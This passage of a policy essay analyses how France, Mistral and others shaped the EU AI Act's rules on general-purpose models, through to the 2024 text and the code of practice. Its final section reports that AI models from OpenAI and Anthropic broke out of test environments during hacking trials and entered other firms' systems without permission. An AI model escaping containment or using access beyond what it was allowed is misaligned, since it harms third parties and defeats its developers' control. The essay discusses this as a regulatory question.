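Corporate Europe Observatory argues that Mistral and Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales" in the negotiations. Mistral's representatives met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, a little over two months after the company was founded. Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, had dinner with Macron at the Élysée Palace. Stanislas Polu, Dust's founder, wrote afterwards that for the first time in his life he had said something one week and seen the head of state announce something based on it the next. Mensch and O sat on the government's advisory committee on generative AI.

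Corporate Europe Observatory is a campaign group and chose its evidence to make a case. A government that wants a national AI industry will talk to the people building one, and the committee also included Meta, Google, Renault and Dassault Systèmes. Polu's remark shows that access could be effective, but not that it changed France's position on the Act, because he did not say what he had told Macron. It would be more telling to know whether the other side had similar access. The group counts 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 as meetings with business, but it gives no such figure for the French government.

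France had other interests to consider. Its creative industries wanted developers to disclose their training data, and in December 2023 senators criticised the government over copyright and O's reported conflict of interest, according to PYMNTS's *French Senators Criticize Government’s Role in EU AI Act Negotiations* (2023).

### Cédric O's change of role

O advised Mistral on public affairs until February 2024 and held shares in it through his consultancy. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the French authority that oversees the ethics of public office had forbidden him to lobby his former government colleagues or own shares in technology companies. The group also says his Mistral shares reportedly earned him €23 million. As described, the shareholding is hard to reconcile with the restriction. The lobbying ban concerned the French government, so arguing in public or in Brussels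 would not obviously have broken it. The group does not report that the authority found a breach, or that O was at Macron's dinner.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI safety, made a broader objection. He told O on X, Meyer reported, that former officeholders should stay out of political activities related to their old portfolio. Tegmark's institute was on the opposite side of the dispute from O, but the principle applies regardless of which side the institute took.

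Critics also accuse O of changing his mind. As a minister in 2022, he told a technology conference in New York that "we need more regulation", even if that meant different rules in Europe and the United States. He told the inquiry in 2026 that his positions had not changed "one iota". The two statements can be consistent, because the AI Act in 2022 was still mainly a law about uses of AI, and O continues to support strict rules on those.

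O's account of the dates is less convincing. He said the provisions he objected to had appeared only in September 2023, well after he left office. But France had proposed duties for developers in May 2022, while he was still a minister, and Article 28b dated from June 2023. The September date roughly fits only the plan to select models by training compute, which negotiators discussed in October. Much of his testimony was about that plan, so he may have been referring only to that, but he had also publicly attacked the earlier rules.

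*Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter sent to the EU institutions in June 2023, complained that Parliament would heavily regulate foundation models "regardless of their use cases" and warned that companies would leave Europe and investors would withdraw. Cédric O was one of its initiators. The list of signatories describes him only as a former secretary of state, although he had been working with Mistral since April.

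Mistral's three founders signed openly under the company's name. Yann LeCun of Meta also signed, as did the heads of Siemens, Renault and Carrefour. These last signatures complicate the argument that the researchers made in Le Monde, because large industrial companies would mostly be customers of model developers, yet their leaders evidently did not think Article 28b would protect them. Perhaps they expected developers to pass on the costs, or were confident of getting the information they needed by contract, but neither explanation would reassure a company of ten people.

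The signatories accepted some duties for developers. In the English text they called safety testing before a model's release one of the "requirements that must be enforced". The weaker German version, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), calls such tests an aspect that must of course be examined. Both versions propose broad principles in law, with an expert EU body to apply them.

### Microsoft's €15 million

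In February 2024, two months after the political deal on the Act, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and invested €15 million in the company. Microsoft was already OpenAI's main backer. Mistral would train its models on Microsoft's servers and distribute them there, although its supporters had argued for lighter rules so that Europe could have AI of its own.

The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether Microsoft and Mistral had been planning their partnership during the negotiations. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, he reported that many people involved had noticed Microsoft, Google and others lobbying less towards the end, since Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft. The Commission said it would look at the partnership under competition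 law.

Mistral had its own reasons to oppose the rules, and its founders had done so openly eight months before the investment. The investment was also small compared with Mistral's first funding round. Other technology companies also opposed the proposals publicly, through a joint statement by European and international industry associations that DOT Europe published on 27 November 2023. American companies probably did benefit from Mistral's campaign, since a French start-up made a more sympathetic case than Microsoft could. But a shared interest is enough to explain this, and the timing of the deal is not enough to show a secret arrangement.

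Mensch told the inquiry in 2026 that American venture capital funds held less than 30% of Mistral, and that he would have been delighted to take European money if there had been any. He said the company had turned down offers to buy it and intended to stay independent.

### Le Maire and ASML

Le Maire left the government in September 2024 and later advised ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines used to produce advanced computer chips. In September 2025 ASML became Mistral's largest shareholder. The two companies had commercial and political reasons for the deal: Mensch said in 2026 that Mistral also works for ASML, and O named ASML as one of the few parts of the technology industry that Europeans still control. Le Maire's motives in 2023 cannot be inferred from these later events. ASML invested almost two years after the non-paper, and the start-up France was defending in 2023 was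 only a few months old.

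## What France won and lost in the final law

The Commission circulated a compromise on Sunday 19 November 2023, the day after the non-paper from France, Germany and Italy. It kept the two tiers that the three governments had rejected, but offered "codes of practice" to developers in the upper one. That tier was for models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. *EU AI legislation Commission seeks to reinstate framework focusing on AI* explains that the compromise also separated general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, roughly what negotiators had called foundation models, from the systems that companies build on them. One day is very little time to draft such a text, so the Commission probably started from what the governments had told it since the talks broke down.

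### Spain's version of 28 November

Spain revised the text and sent it to the other governments nine days later, in a Council of the EU note with restricted circulation. The note described the new rules as containing "only very limited obligations".

Every developer of a GPAI model would have to evaluate it, document it, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers in the upper tier would also have to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against cyberattacks and help the Commission write the codes. A model would enter that tier if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it.

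Several details were closer to the non-paper's position. A developer that followed an approved code would have a "presumption of conformity", meaning the authorities would initially assume that it was obeying the law. A developer that chose not to follow one could cite other "self- or co-regulatory instruments". The Commission could impose fines, at a percentage that Spain left blank, but not until a year after it had published the necessary implementing rules.

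The model card, the one firm duty in the non-paper, is named only in a footnote, which proposes that the preamble mention the possibility of using one. The annex on documentation still includes most of what the three governments wanted on the card, including the number of parameters, the model's intended tasks and evaluation results. Downstream companies also got a right to complain about a developer, much like the reporting channel in the non-paper. Unlike under the non-paper, a developer would now owe all this to an authority that could fine it.

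### The December deal

The last trilogue began on the afternoon of Wednesday 6 December and ended shortly before midnight on Friday. Agence Europe reported that negotiators settled the rules on models within the first 22 hours. It concluded that Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed" over the codes of conduct that France, Germany and Italy wanted.

A draft dated 6 December, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), mostly supports that verdict. It lowered the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 and required upper-tier models to be tested by attacking them. Following a code no longer created a presumption of conformity; only following a European technical standard could do that. The draft also dropped the reference to other self-regulatory instruments. But it removed the duty to evaluate models below the upper tier.

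The number of business users no longer put a model in the upper tier automatically. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) reports that it became one of the criteria the AI Office, the new supervisory body inside the Commission, could use to place a model there. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so it would have fallen below the compute threshold in Spain's version, though OpenAI's business customers would probably have brought it in anyway. Under the December version, its estimated compute alone was enough to put it in the upper tier.

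### Macron's complaint and the French holdout

Macron attacked the deal on 11 December, at an event on innovation in Toulouse. He said it was a bad idea to regulate things that Europe no longer produces or invents, according to a translated report by the Financial News Agency. Brussels Signal's *EU’s AI regulation framework ‘not a good idea’, Macron says* (2023) quotes him less fully and presents his remark as a rejection of the whole law. He complained specifically about the rules on foundation models, which Britain would not have. He said "we will have to come back" to the rules if Europe lost leading companies because of them.

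Barrot was more diplomatic and called the deal a "step". Le Maire is not known to have publicly asked for the deal to be revisited. That demand came from Macron and the French government as a whole.

France would not endorse the agreement before officials had finished writing the legal text. This was reasonable, since much of the detail was unsettled, but it also gave France several weeks to ask for changes. The Financial News Agency reported preliminary discussions among France, Germany and Italy about amending or blocking the law, while people close to the negotiations expected it to pass.

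Germany accepted the text on 30 January 2024, which left France with little leverage. France and Italy together have a little over a quarter of the EU's population. To block the law, they would have needed Poland and one other country, or a larger group of smaller countries, at a time when most governments wanted to finish it.

France gave way on 2 February, when the member states' ambassadors approved the deal. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* cites a source who said there were few last-minute changes, although France and Germany had spent the previous weeks asking for looser requirements, including for the most powerful models. France reportedly yielded on the public summary of training data and on the compute threshold.

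France may have gained a few words in return. The preamble of the final Act says that the summary of training content should take "due account" of trade secrets, a phrase missing from the corresponding passage in the draft of 6 December. But the same sentence now also says that the summary should help copyright holders enforce their rights, so whoever asked for the trade secrets wording got it alongside a concession to copyright holders.

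### What the Act requires of model developers

Article 53 of the Act applies to every provider of a GPAI model. The provider must:

- keep technical documentation, which the AI Office and national authorities can request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do and to meet their own legal duties;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including for respecting owners who have opted out of text and data mining;
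- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

The first two duties do not apply to a model released under a free and open-source licence if its parameters and the information on its architecture and use are public. The copyright policy and the summary are still required. This exception does not cover models with systemic risk.

Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. Agence Europe's account of the deal wrongly described this threshold as a speed. A common way to estimate the total is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (the word fragments a model learns from) and then by six. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

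A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 70 billion × 10 trillion = 4.2 × 10^24 operations, less than half the threshold of 10^25. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^25, well above it. Spain's proposed threshold of 10^26 would have exempted the second model too, unless it had enough business users. A model the size of Mistral 7B would need about 240 trillion tokens to cross even the 10^25 threshold. Since Mistral had released it under an open licence, Article 53 would have required little from the company beyond a copyright policy and a training summary.

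Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can release the model without waiting for a reply, and can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it can change the threshold as technology improves. The power to change the threshold partly answers Cédric O's worry that a fixed number would eventually catch small companies, but only if the Commission acts in time.

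Article 55 also requires providers in the upper tier to evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Article 56 provides for codes of practice that they can use to show compliance. Article 101 allows the Commission to fine any GPAI provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

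| Text | Who is bound | Main duties | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament's text, June 2023 | Every developer of a foundation model | Reduce foreseeable harm, govern training data, test with independent experts, document and register the model | Fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover |
| Non-paper, 18 November 2023 | Every developer of a foundation model | Publish a model card and follow a code of conduct | None at first; possible after repeated, uncorrected breaches |
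| November compromise, in Spain's version of the 28th | Every GPAI developer, with extra duties above 10^26 operations or 10,000 business users | All: evaluation, documentation, copyright policy, training summary. Upper tier: risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Fines at a percentage still open, after a year's delay |
| Final Act, 2024 | Every GPAI provider, with a partial open-source exception and extra duties above 10^25 operations or after designation | All: documentation, copyright policy, training summary. Upper tier: evaluation, adversarial testing, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, from August 2026 |

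### How much of the result was French

France lost on the principle. It had wanted no statutory duties on models, but the final Act imposes them on every provider. The maximum fine is even higher than in Parliament's text.

The final law still requires less of developers of ordinary models than Article 28b would have. They do not have to reduce foreseeable harm, run a quality management system or register their models. The October plan, which France opposed, had already reserved the heavier duties for the most capable models. France's resistance in November contributed at most by making Parliament more willing to accept light duties for the rest.

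The codes of practice are a much clearer gain. Neither Parliament nor the Council had proposed anything like them before the non-paper, and they entered the text the day after it. The G7's code for AI developers was another obvious model, but the non-paper had pointed to that too. However, France, Germany and Italy wanted codes instead of binding rules, and a developer that ignores the code still has to obey the law.

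They probably also had some influence on audits. The outside audits planned in October for very capable models had been dropped by 28 November, and the final Act lets providers do the testing themselves. The breakdown of 10 November is the most likely reason, although some companies, including Aleph Alpha, had been willing to accept audits for closed models.

The delay in fines looks like a weaker version of the non-paper's observation period. The duties on models began to apply on 2 August 2025 and the fines a year later, so providers got a year without sanctions. But that year ended on a fixed date, whereas the non-paper's period might never have led to sanctions.

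Parliament, rather than France, most likely requested the open-source exception, though it suited Mistral very well. In its note of 28 November, Spain's presidency asked the governments whether they "could accept" such an exemption, which is how a presidency presents someone else's request.

Nearly everything France can plausibly claim to have won was therefore in the text before the December deal. Its holdout in January got more attention because France was by then almost alone, but it produced at best the wording on trade secrets.

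### The code that Mistral signed

The code of practice was due on 2 May 2025 and came out on 10 July. Independent experts drafted it over several rounds of comments, and nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting. This was very different from the industry code that the non-paper seemed to envisage. The final code has 40 measures on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, according to EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service.

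Signing the general-purpose AI code of practice is voluntary. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reports that the Commission promised signatories a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty. Companies that don't sign have to show by other means that they comply with the AI Act, and can expect more requests for information. Mistral signed, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

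The code also restored a requirement for independent outside evaluation that had been dropped from the Act. Signatories with models in the upper tier must use independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, such as when a model is similar to one already known to be safe. France, Germany and Italy had proposed a code in place of hard rules, but on this point the code requires more of developers than the law does.

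France kept pressing for light regulation. Before the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Macron was among the leaders hoping for flexibility in applying the Act to help European start-ups, according to Cyprus Mail's *Paris AI summit draws world leaders and CEOs eager for lighter regulation* (2025). The EU later revised the law, and Parliament gave the changes final approval on 16 June 2026. PayTechLaw's *Simplification before application* explains that the duties on general-purpose models remain central to the revised Act. If France sought deeper changes to those duties in 2026, it did not get them.

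Mistral's view of who benefits from regulation had hardly changed either. Mensch had warned of regulatory capture by American companies in 2023. In September 2026, amid US calls to slow down and regulate AI, the company accused some in the industry of using the moment "to strengthen their market position", according to Boursorama's *Appels à réguler l'IA* (2026). That suspicion is fair for any large company that asks for rules, but Mistral had itself signed up to rules by then.

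### Agents outside their test environments

The Commission has been able to enforce the model rules in full since 2 August 2026. It can demand information from providers, run its own safety evaluations, order corrective measures, take a model off the EU market and impose fines, according to *L'UE a mis en œuvre de nouveaux pouvoirs*.

The first major test came quickly. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had broken out of their test environments during trials of their hacking abilities, reached the public internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026). The victims were the AI platform Hugging Face and three other firms. In October the AI Office asked both developers for more information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission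 was assessing their replies in early December and could open formal investigations before the end of the month.

This case challenges the view that the risk lies in the application. There was no recruitment company, no customer and no intended purpose that a law on uses could classify. The damage came from what the models could do and how well their developers had contained them. Le Maire's side could answer that breaking into computers is already illegal, but criminal law on hacking generally requires intent and does not set security standards for developers' tests.

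The case is also awkward for the Act, because lawyers dispute whether the Act applies, as Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Some argue that its research exemption covers the tests. The Act does exclude research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Spain's version of 28 November included a similar exclusion in its definition of a GPAI model. The definition in the 6 December draft omitted it, and the final text restored it.

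There are two arguments on the other side. Article 55 requires providers to address systemic risks from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use, and negotiators added "development" between the same two drafts. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The developers had not planned to test anything on Hugging Face, so a court would have to decide whether an accident can turn a laboratory test into a real-world one. Much may also depend on whether the models were already on sale in some form, because the exemption ends once a model reaches the market.
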